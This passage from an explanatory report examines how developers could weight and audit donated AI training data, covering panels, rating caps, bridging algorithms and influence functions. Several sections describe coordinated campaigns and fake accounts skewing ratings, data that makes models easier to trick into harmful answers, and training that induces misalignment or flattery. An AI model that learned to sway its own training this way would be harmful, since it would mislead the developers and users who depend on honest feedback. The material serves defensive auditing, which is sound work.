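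The 80% figure may exaggerate how closely the document itself matches public opinion. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Where the text was vague, the model could have relied on what people usually like.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group with a grant from OpenAI, looked for values shared by people with different political positions. *OpenAI x DFT* describes how the institute paid 500 Americans, sampled to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, to discuss difficult questions with a chatbot. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked each participant how ChatGPT should reply and why, then summarised the underlying value on a card. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to send her to a local religious leader might get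 a card about finding wise mentors.

Participants then read stories about a person who had moved from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. If most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a moral graph. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, they dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Afterwards, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side politically.

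The method may have produced much of this agreement. A card about wise mentors omits religion, which may have been what mattered most to the person who suggested a religious leader. A language model wrote the stories, and in the published example the character "realizes" that the second value covers everything the first one did, which makes the second value hard to vote against. Each arrow also received few votes, at most 21 on average, given 500 people with three stories each. The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, and they expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had real consequences.

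### Is it fair to give donors more influence?

A model has values whether or not anyone donates data. *Collective Constitutional AI* notes that existing models tend to reflect a limited slice of society, and Zhang's team found that nearly all models give mostly secular answers. A developer who ignores donors therefore gets a model shaped by its staff, its paid raters and the web's most prolific writers, rather than a neutral one.

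That is a good reason to let someone correct the defaults, but the people who donate data may not be the right ones to do it. If a model leans secular and most donors do too, their data will probably make it more secular.

A better argument for donors is the effort they make. A panel gives someone who has never thought about wheelchairs the same vote as someone who uses one, and it may not include a wheelchair user with a rare condition. Someone who spends an evening documenting how a chatbot gets their disability wrong probably has a stake in the chatbot's answers and knows things that most panellists don't.

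The effort people put into donating data depends on how hard donating is for them as well as how much they care. An hour is easy to spare for a retired engineer, or for a campaigner whose employer pays for the time. A parent with two jobs may care more than either of them and still not donate. Effort is a fair guide to how much people care only among those who find donating about equally hard.

Language and organisation also affect who takes part. A form in English shuts out most of the world, and a group with a large mailing list can recruit thousands of donors in a day. Supporters can reply that Common Voice found volunteers in hundreds of languages, and that a developer could translate its forms, shorten them or pay people for their time. These steps would help people who want to donate and can't, but they would do less to limit the influence of organised groups, whose members could use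 the easier forms too.

Critics also object that no one chose the donors. Donors can answer that no one elected the company's staff or the members of a panel either. The comparison with staff is reasonable, but a random panel has a justification that donors lack, because everyone has the same chance of selection and nobody gains influence by being keen, rich or well organised. A cooperative's justification is that its members can vote out the board. Its claim to speak for people is strongest on subjects that mainly concern those members, such as how a model retells a community's oral histories. On assisted dying, a nurses' cooperative would be one of several interested parties.

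When a developer treats donations as votes on how the model should behave towards everyone, it matters whether anyone chose the donors, but it doesn't matter when donors are reporting factual errors.

### Do panels do better?

The results from a truly random panel of 1,000 people would usually come within about 3 percentage points of what the whole country thinks. Estimates based on fewer people are less precise. OpenAI's survey averaged fewer than 40 participants per country outside the US, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 points.

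None of the three panels was truly random, either. The moral graph's participants came from the paid-research site Prolific, and OpenAI accepted only people who could read English. So panels have a self-selection problem too, but their organisers can at least set quotas for age, sex and political party in advance, whereas an open donation programme must accept whoever volunteers.

Most panels are also brief. The moral graph took each participant 15 to 20 minutes. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another, so they might have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety. An organiser could give people several days to question experts and one another. But longer panels cost more, and people with little free time would be more likely to refuse, a problem that donation shares.

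The objection that the company controls the process is harder to answer. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers, interpreted the rankings and decided which changes to accept. It didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and it was less willing to change its highest-level rules. The company had some good reasons to make the final decisions itself. For example, people who judge one conversation at a time can't see whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale. But participants had no way to tell whether the company made a decision for a sound reason or because it was convenient.

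Outside organisers can reduce this control. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. Participants could submit their own statements as well as rank other people's. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* says OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the findings and respond to them. A company that makes this promise has to answer the panel, but it doesn't have to change anything.

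Donors, rather than the company, could also supply the questions. They could submit real conversations in which they thought a model had behaved badly. An independent organiser could then pick some of these conversations at random, and a panel could decide how the model should have replied. A campaign that submitted a large number of examples would get more of the panel's attention, but no extra votes on the answers.

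## How could developers weight contributions?

A developer that treats donated ratings as votes has to decide how much each one should count. Suppose it asks volunteers to compare two kinds of chatbot answer about eating meat. Answer A mentions animal suffering and answer B doesn't. Ten campaigners give 50 comparisons each and always choose A. Another 90 people give two comparisons each and choose A 40% of the time. In the raw data, 572 of the 680 comparisons favour A, so a reward model trained on them would score A well above B, even though most donors prefer B.

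| Method | A's share with 10 campaigners | A's share with 110 campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Count every comparison | 84% | 98% |
| One person, one vote | 46% | 73% |
| Give campaigners their share of the public (2%) | 41% | 41% |

In the last column, the campaign has recruited 100 more people who behave like the first ten.

### Limiting each person's influence

The simplest remedy is a cap. If a donor gives n comparisons and the cap is c, each of that donor's comparisons gets a weight of

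min(1, c / n)

With a cap of 10, the ten campaigners' 500 comparisons count as 100, and A's share falls from 84% to 61%. With a cap of 2, every donor in the example has the same influence, and A's share is 46%.

A tight cap on each person's weight wastes work, because someone who carefully rates 50 medical answers counts for no more than someone who gives two quick ratings. A developer could reduce this waste by applying the cap to each subject separately.

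A few very active people can affect results even in a huge system. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied the fact-checking system on X, where users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. About 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters were also the most politically polarised. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active of roughly 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status. The researchers didn't check whether those notes were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ten misused their influence. They suggest testing a cap.

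Caps fail when one person can open several accounts. If each of the ten campaigners opened ten extra accounts, they would have 110 votes and A would get 73%, the same as if they had recruited 100 real people. A cap therefore needs some proof that each account belongs to a different person. For the 2021 pilot of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, Twitter required a phone number verified through a trusted US carrier (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where volunteers compare chatbots without creating an account. This makes it easy to take part, and the site has had more than 300,000 visitors, but its organisers would struggle to cap anyone's votes.

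Identity checks would also put off some honest donors, since anonymity increased people's willingness to share their chats more than any other factor in Alzughbi's survey. And the checks don't stop a campaign from recruiting real people to donate.

### Matching donors to the public

Post-stratification reweights donors so that each group has the same share as in the population. Each member of a group gets a weight of

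group's share of the public / group's share of the donors

Campaigners are 2% of the public but 10% of the first 100 donors, so each gets a weight of 0.2. Each of the other 90 donors gets a weight of 98 / 90, or about 1.09. If the rest of the public splits the same way as those 90, A's share is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 40%, or about 41%. After the recruitment drive, campaigners are 55% of donors and each one's weight drops to 0.036, so the result doesn't change.

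The developer must know who belongs to the campaign to do this, and campaigners have an obvious reason not to say. Donation tools that ask about donors tend to ask for age, gender and country. If campaigners resemble other donors on those traits, reweighting leaves A at 73%.

Weighting by the wrong characteristic can even help a campaign. Suppose 60% of the public has no degree, but only 20 of the first 100 donors say they have none, and ten of those 20 are the campaigners. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 3. A's share rises from 46% to 58%, because the campaigners hold half the weight given to people without a degree. A campaign that knew which groups were underrepresented among donors could tell its members to say they belong to those groups.

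Wojcik and colleagues used weights of this kind, based on age, gender and Twitter activity, in the surveys that tested Birdwatch. They also trimmed extreme weights, a common precaution that keeps a few unusual respondents from dominating the result but leaves some of the imbalance.

In Meng's formula, post-stratification removes only the part of the correlation between donating and opinion that the recorded groups explain. It also can't add information. The 41% depends on 90 people's answers, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points even if the weights are right and those 90 people are typical.

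### Estimating each rater's bias

Another approach tries to separate what raters think of an answer from their fondness for one feature of it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The developer names a feature, such as length, and the method gives each rater k a bias θk (theta) towards answers that have it. The chance that the rater prefers A to B is then

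1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + θk × (dA − dB))))

Here rA and rB are the answers' rewards, and dA and dB are 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. If the answers are equally good and only A has the feature, a rater with a bias of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. The method estimates the biases while it trains the model. A vote changes the model less than usual if it fits the rater's bias, and more if it goes against it.

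Ferrara and colleagues tested this on answers signed with first names, using 60 simulated raters who mostly favoured certain names. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO raised it only to 55%. Across two models and two kinds of name, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift. With 227 real annotators, who tended to favour longer answers, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

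The method can't remove a bias that nobody has named. It also can't distinguish a bias shared by all raters from a real difference in quality, because both predict the same votes. So by default it keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. Ferrara and colleagues call choosing any other target a normative decision.

In the campaigner example, the developer would name "mentions animal suffering" as the feature. Because the campaigners always choose A, their estimated bias grows without limit and the model learns almost nothing from their votes. But the same happens to an ordinary donor who gives two comparisons and picks the same side both times, as about half of the 90 ordinary donors would if each choice were independent. And since every comparison is between an answer with the feature and one without it, the default would leave the model roughly unchanged, whatever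 the donors wanted. BA-DPO is therefore a poor way to settle a moral disagreement, though it is a good way to stop a model from learning something the developer already considers irrelevant, such as a preference for long answers.

### Medians, and how Tournesol uses them

If donors score answers instead of choosing between them, a developer can limit the effect of exaggeration by using the median, or middle score, rather than the average. Suppose donors score answer A from −10 to 10. Of the 90 ordinary donors, 36 give it 2 and 54 give it −2. The ten campaigners also think it deserves a 2. If they say so, the average is −0.16, but if they exaggerate and give it 10, the average rises to 0.64. The median is −2 either way. However, the median protects the result only while campaigners are outnumbered. If 110 of 200 donors are campaigners who give A a 10, the median is 10.

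Tournesol, a website run by a Swiss association, combines a statistic similar to the median with other protections. Its volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the site's scoring system, which has handled more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos by over 10,000 users.

The system first decides how far to trust each account. Someone with an email address from an organisation such as the World Health Organization gets full trust, while someone with an address from a free service, where anyone can open many accounts, gets none. Users can also vouch for one another. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives that person about 13% of full trust. A user's vouches can add at most four times the user's own trust in total, however many fake accounts the user vouches for.

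Untrusted accounts still get some say, but on each video their combined extra votes can't exceed two plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who compared it. Suppose all 100 original donors in the campaigner example were trusted and the campaigners then opened 100 fake accounts. Those accounts would get 12 votes between them, so A's share would be 52% instead of 73%. Private votes count for half because outsiders can't check them.

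Tournesol then turns each user's comparisons into that user's own scores, so someone who makes 50 comparisons doesn't get 50 votes on one video. To combine the users' scores, it aims for the level that 80% of the voting weight meets or exceeds, rather than the 50% a median would use. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over those that half the community loves and the other half hates. Tournesol also limits how far any one full vote can move a video's score, to about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

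The 80% rule makes a score hard to raise but easy to lower. With 110 campaigners among 200 donors, A's score would stay at −2, because 54 people (27%) still give it −2. But if the campaigners gave B −10, B's score would fall to −10 and A would win.

In simulations, tighter limits on each user's influence made Tournesol's scores more resistant to hostile users, while looser limits made the scores more accurate when most users were honest. The live site shows that volunteers can use such a system at a moderate scale. Nobody can check whether its scores are right, because nobody knows how widely each video should be recommended.

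### Removing the gain from exaggeration

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they think. Majority voting has this property when there are only two answers, but training a model involves choosing among a vast number of possible behaviours.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing training methods are not strategyproof, meaning a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. In an example like one used in their proofs, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for sources. If both raters are honest, X wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike sources as much as the second likes them, X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The first rater's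 satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad.

Full protection against strategic reporting can make the model much worse for donors. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. With 100 donors, such a method could guarantee only 1% of the achievable satisfaction.

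They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and picks the model with the best worst-case score within that uncertainty. If each rater gives n comparisons and there are d features, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d / n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

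The loss in accuracy has two parts, one proportional to √(d / k) and the other to k × √(d / n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, and n is the number of comparisons each rater gives. More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. With 100 raters and one feature, and ignoring constants, each rater would have to give 10,000 comparisons to bring the second part down to 1, but most donors in the example give two.

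The proofs also assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve, which volunteers usually don't. A strategyproof rule doesn't limit the influence of campaigners who report their views honestly. If 110 of the 200 donors sincerely prefer A, the median will favour A.

### How bridging works

Bridging rewards answers that win approval from people who usually disagree, so a campaign can't succeed by mobilising only its own side. Twitter replaced Birdwatch's majority rule with bridging in early March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) concludes that the change reduced polarisation.

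Wojcik and colleagues set out the formula. For each rater and note,

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The rater intercept is high for generous raters. The factors place raters and notes on a line, with raters who judge notes alike close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's score is its intercept, which is what remains after the formula accounts for generosity and viewpoint. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, adjusting them together until the predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. It also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can and only the rest to the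 note.

To use this for chatbots, a developer would ask donors to approve or reject each answer separately. Suppose the campaign has recruited its extra 100 people. The 110 campaigners and the 36 others who prefer A have factors of 1, and the 54 who prefer B have factors of −1. Each side approves only its own answer. A third answer, C, gives the information the user asked for and offers to discuss animal welfare, and 70% of each side approves of it. If we take the overall mean as 0.5 and the rater intercepts as zero, and ignore the penalties, which hardly matter with this many ratings, an answer's average rating is 0.5 + its intercept + its factor among those who prefer A, and 0.5 + its intercept − its factor among those who prefer B. Its intercept is therefore the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.5.

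| Answer | Approval on A's side (146 people) | Approval on B's side (54 people) | Approval among all donors | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 73% | 0 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 27% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.2 |

A wins under simple approval but loses to C under bridging, where A would do no better if the campaign recruited another thousand people like its existing members. Even C would score below the 0.40 that Birdwatch required before it published a note.

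This depends on placing people correctly, which takes a history of ratings. Birdwatch ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings. In the original example, that rule would have excluded all 90 ordinary donors and kept only the campaigners. Birdwatch also ran the calculation a second time without raters who had agreed with the first result less than 66% of the time or who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters. Like Galaxy Zoo's weights, the agreement filter can silence people who hold an unpopular view.

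A campaign can also try to defeat bridging by withholding approval. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports tests on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. Hostile raters could completely degrade the system when they made up 5–20% of the total, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Hostile raters who coordinated could suppress the notes they targeted and leave the rest almost untouched.

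Something similar may have happened on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark as unhelpful a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later, though the article doesn't prove that the appeal was the cause. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

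### Does bridging pick better notes?

In a survey that helped Twitter's own researchers choose the algorithm, people who saw a note picked by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes picked by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Republicans found bridging's notes more helpful than the baselines' by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three. In a later survey, which didn't include the older rule, the reduction for bridging was 26%.

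*Community Notes* (2025) cites research finding that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. The bigger problem is that bridging can leave out accurate notes. The paper also cites a 2024 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear.

Community Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to be published. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.3 million notes and found that X had published 10.85% of them. It published 27% of notes about scams, but only 7% of those about elections or immigration.

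Their main finding is that X's single line doesn't capture all the disagreement. When they gave each rater and note a second factor, the formula's errors on ratings it wasn't fitted to fell by 6%, while adding a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first factor as left versus right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, and leave open whether X should publish them. Requiring agreement on both factors would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement on either would be looser.

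For a chatbot, the important divides might be between religious and secular people, or between vegans and farmers. A developer that looked only for agreement between the political left and right could approve an answer that every secular person liked and every religious person disliked.

Bridging is also slow. Nudo and colleagues cite an average delay of more than 24 hours before a note appears, by which time many people have already seen the post. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, such criticism led X to pilot a new way of scoring notes in November 2025. For a developer that trains a model over months, a shortage of raters would matter more than delay. Notes in Greek script get a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes only 7.8% of the Greek-script notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos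 adjusted for the number of ratings, that figure rose to 11.7%, about the same as for notes in general.

All this evidence concerns short factual corrections. A developer shouldn't use bridging to decide whether a vaccine works, because it would rank a vague answer that offends nobody above a true one that one side rejects. Bridging is better suited to questions of tone and emphasis, such as how to bring up animal welfare without lecturing.

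### What no weighting can settle

Every weighting method needs a target population, and the choice of population can decide the result. Suppose 40% of people in one country prefer A, compared with 65% in a second country with four times as many inhabitants. If the first country supplies 80% of the chatbot's users, A has 45% support among users but 60% among the two countries' inhabitants. Developers could reasonably choose either population, since users receive the answers but other people also live with the effects, and they can't settle that choice with a formula.

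Weighting also treats a moral claim as one preference among many. If the ten campaigners are right about animal suffering, their view shouldn't be ignored because campaigners make up only 2% of the public. Averaging especially disadvantages small groups with a great deal at stake. If one in 500 people is deaf and signs, post-stratification gives this group 0.2% of the total weight in deciding how a chatbot talks about deafness.

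Giving more weight to people who feel strongly isn't a good solution, because people on the other side may feel just as strongly, and anyone can claim to. A developer could give more weight to the people an answer affects most, but it would have to decide who they are. It could also protect some principles, such as not demeaning people for a disability, from any vote. A minority's best contribution may be an argument, because the developer can judge it on its merits however few people make it.

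Comparison data record which answer a rater chose, but not why. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One rater may put accuracy first, another referring the person to a doctor, and a third keeping them calm, so each may choose a different answer. The paper warns that reducing such disagreements to one correct label risks a "tyranny of the majority". It also finds that training on human preferences may not be enough to make a language model rank principles as the raters did, so even perfectly weighted contributions wouldn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

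### Keeping more than one answer

When raters disagree, a developer could train several models, each on the preferences of one type of rater, rather than choose whose preferences prevail. This costs more and requires identifying the types. When Ferrara and colleagues tried one such method on their 60 simulated raters, who belonged to three equal classes, it put 54 to 58 of them into a single type. The method also took five times as many training steps as any other they tested.

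A single model can also keep several answers available by describing the main positions or asking what kind of reply the person wants. The developer would then use donors' ratings to learn which answers different people find acceptable. Support from 40% of donors would be a reason to keep an answer, even without a majority.

This works less well when the choice affects someone other than the user, or when the user hasn't expressed a view. If someone only wants a meat recipe, the reply either mentions the animals or doesn't, so a developer that adds a setting still has to choose the default.

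## How could developers audit contributions?

A developer needs to know who gave donations and what a model would learn from them to weight them sensibly. The developer can inspect the data before training, compare models trained with and without the data, and, if it planned ahead, later remove a group's contribution. Several of these checks work only after someone has decided which values count as a problem.

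### Records and signs of coordination

Developers can do the easiest checks when a donation arrives. They can record a donor code, the date, the version of the consent form and the name of the model that wrote the answers, since training on a transcript mostly passes on that model's habits. Donor codes let them count how much each person gave and delete everything from someone who withdraws. But a consent record shows only that the account holder agreed, and the donation may contain details about other people who did not.

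Software can find copied texts by cutting each one into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then dividing the number of runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs across the two. Two essays with 400 distinct runs each that share 300 of them score 300 / 500, or 60%. Essays written independently would usually score close to zero. Campaigners can evade this check by having a language model reword one essay a thousand times. Software that compares meaning instead of wording would catch more of these copies, but it would also flag essays by strangers who share a common opinion.

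Timing can also reveal coordination. If comparisons about farming normally arrive independently at an average of four an hour, an hour with 15 or more should occur only about once in 50,000 hours. A campaign could cause such a burst, but so could a television documentary or publicity of the kind that brought OpenAssistant its Spanish speakers, so developers have good reason to read the donations in a burst but shouldn't reject them for their timing alone.

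Developers can't tell what donors' ratings reward just by asking donors what they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM's participants said mattered to them with how they scored 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, predicted the scores at least as well as the ones it had asked about. Written comments were more revealing. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length.

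### Putting the ratings into words

Nobody can read 200,000 comparisons, so researchers have built tools that summarise what a set of ratings rewards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
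3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each principle to the data, to see how often it predicts what the raters chose.
5. The software keeps the principles that predict best.

In the hardest test, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human ratings, so that the right principles were ones a language model would normally reject. When given principles extracted from these reversed ratings, a model matched 61% of the reversed choices it hadn't seen, compared with 34% without them. The principles still may not reflect the raters' actual reasons, because different lists of principles can explain the same ratings equally well.

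In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each of the two answers being compared into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 features, and a language model names the features from examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Across seven datasets, predicting the preferred answer from these features achieved, on average, 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

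The tool showed that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, which Inverse Constitutional AI had missed. In the votes where the refusal feature was strongest, the losing answers had rightly refused toxic requests, so Movva's team reversed the top 1,000 of these votes and retrained a reward model. The model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities didn't measurably change.

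That is good evidence that the tool finds votes that matter. But a developer that reverses a vote records the donor as preferring an answer they rejected. It would be more honest towards donors to leave those votes out and publish how many were excluded.

The summaries can also mislead. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. An auditor should therefore run such a tool separately on a donated batch and on the developer's other ratings, and read the examples behind any large difference.

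### The state raters are in

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing for the effects of strain on raters, which neither tool measures. They suspect that raters under strain, for instance after reading about abuse for hours, start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for an answer by δ, the overall preference for it rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12.

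Shared conditions also make the ratings less informative. If people work in groups of n, and the correlation within a group is ρ (rho), the formula divides the number of raters by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The same calculation would apply to 200 campaigners who had all read the same instructions.

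To look for the effect, an auditor would check whether raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing finished models with 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and comparing how often the replies validate feelings with how often they suggest help. They haven't yet run this test, so the bias remains a hypothesis. Even if the test found a difference between models, it couldn't show that raters' states had caused it.

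Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts ratings they have set aside from the same raters. This test can't reveal a bias that those raters share. If campaigners supplied both the training ratings and the set-aside ratings, the model will do well because it has learned the campaign's view. Developers should test the model on ratings from people they recruited separately.

### Persona vectors

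Written texts and transcripts have no votes to summarise, but a developer can examine a model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent text internally. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Software prompts a model to give flattering and plain answers, averages the activations for each kind, and subtracts the plain average from the flattering one.

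Suppose a model had only two activations, and flattering answers averaged (3, 1) while plain ones averaged (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first activation, so the flattery direction runs along it. A donated answer at (2.5, 4) therefore has a projection of 2.5. If the model's own answer to the same prompt has a projection of 1.2, training on the donated answer should make the model more flattering.

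Anthropic tested this on a large public collection of real conversations. Models trained on the samples that scored highest for a trait showed more of that trait than models trained on random samples, and low-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The method also flagged samples that a language model judge had passed, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which scored high on flattery. *DataShield* (2026) applies the same idea to compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 riskiest samples made two small models much easier to trick into harmful answers, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 safest didn't.

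Anthropic's researchers studied seven traits: evil, flattery, making things up, politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To screen for a contested value, a developer would first have to define it, much as the animal advocates did when they built a probe to score texts for compassion.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a more serious gap. For each of 12 facts from recent news, they made two sets of training data asserting the same falsehood. One set came from a model told to state the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a story in which the falsehood was true. Training on the first set made a model more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts, but persona vectors scored the two sets about equally. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any set.

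The researchers think misalignment grows when a model has to assert something it still represents as false, and that the story caused less misalignment because models came to believe it. A developer that tested donated essays only for misalignment might therefore prefer those whose false claims the model believed most fully, so someone still has to check whether the research an essay cites exists.

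### Training with and without a group's data

The most direct test is to train one version of a model with a group's donations and another without them, then compare the two on value tests the developer chose in advance. A third version should leave out the same amount of randomly chosen data, because having less data can also change a model.

The developer also needs to repeat each run, since two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data. Suppose a model's score on a test varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points, so a real shift of 4 points could easily be mistaken for noise. With five runs of each, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

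Training a leading model ten times to check one group of donors would be impractical. A developer could repeat only the fine-tuning, or use a smaller model, though the same data might affect a larger model differently. Retraining just the reward model, as Movva's team did, takes even less compute, but the effect on the finished chatbot also depends on how strongly reinforcement learning optimizes for the reward model's scores.

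Removing one group's donations at a time can miss the influence of groups that duplicate each other. Suppose two campaigns donate similar material, and either would be enough to make a chatbot bring up animal welfare. Removing either one alone wouldn't change that, so an auditor would conclude that neither had any influence. Testing every combination of ten groups would take 1,024 versions of the model. In practice, an auditor would have to guess which groups overlap and remove those together.

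### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. They approximate how much a model's error on a chosen set of test comparisons would change if one example counted slightly more:

influence = −(test gradient) × H⁻¹ × (example's gradient)

The example's gradient describes how training on it would shift the model's parameters, and H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the training data as a whole limit that shift. The test gradient describes how the test error changes as the parameters change. A positive result means the example increases the test error.

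The approximation works better for single examples than for groups. With 60 votes for answer A and 40 for answer B, the reward gap is 0.41. The estimated effect of removing one vote for A is 1/60, or 0.0167, close to the true effect of 0.0168. For removing 30 votes for A, the estimate is 0.50, but the gap falls by 0.69, to −0.29. An auditor who added up the estimates for a campaign's 30 votes would understate its effect by more than a quarter. Neural networks also break some of the assumptions behind the formula, which adds error.

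The calculation needs a lot of storage even for small models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a reward model with 42 million adjustable numbers, and each training example's gradient took up 160 megabytes. At that size, the gradients for all 15,000 examples would take up 2.4 terabytes. Compressing each one to 256 kilobytes reduced the total to about 4 gigabytes.

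Researchers tested influence estimates by altering about 7% of the labels to favour longer answers, or about 4% to favour flattering ones. The estimates identified the altered labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection methods did. Reviewers also checked 100 examples that the method had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be mislabelled, so a developer that automatically deleted every flagged example would have removed more sound ratings than bad ones. A simpler method compares the gradients directly, but according to *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), it may be worse at finding harmful examples, which auditors most want to find.

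An audit's results also depend on the test comparisons. To find a bias towards long answers, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short. If an auditor's test set treated answers that don't mention animals as correct, every vote for mentioning them would look harmful.

### Keeping data in removable modules

If an audit finds a problem with a dataset after training, the developer usually can't remove the dataset's influence from the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a model that makes removal possible. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. For each further dataset, they copied part of every layer, froze everything else, and trained only the copy. They then joined the copies, called experts, into one model with a router that chooses which experts process each token. Since only one expert has learned from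 a given dataset, deleting that expert removes the dataset's influence.

When the team removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. A version with four experts, which kept the data apart, averaged 47.8 across eight groups of tests. That was lower than the 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together with about twice the computing, but higher than the 46.3 for a joint model with the same computing budget.

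These tests measured ability, not values, and each expert learned from 50 billion tokens, far more than most groups of donors could supply. The method also works badly for post-training, where developers would use most donated ratings. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing the shared layers made experts much worse at this stage. They instead let those layers change and averaged them when joining the experts.

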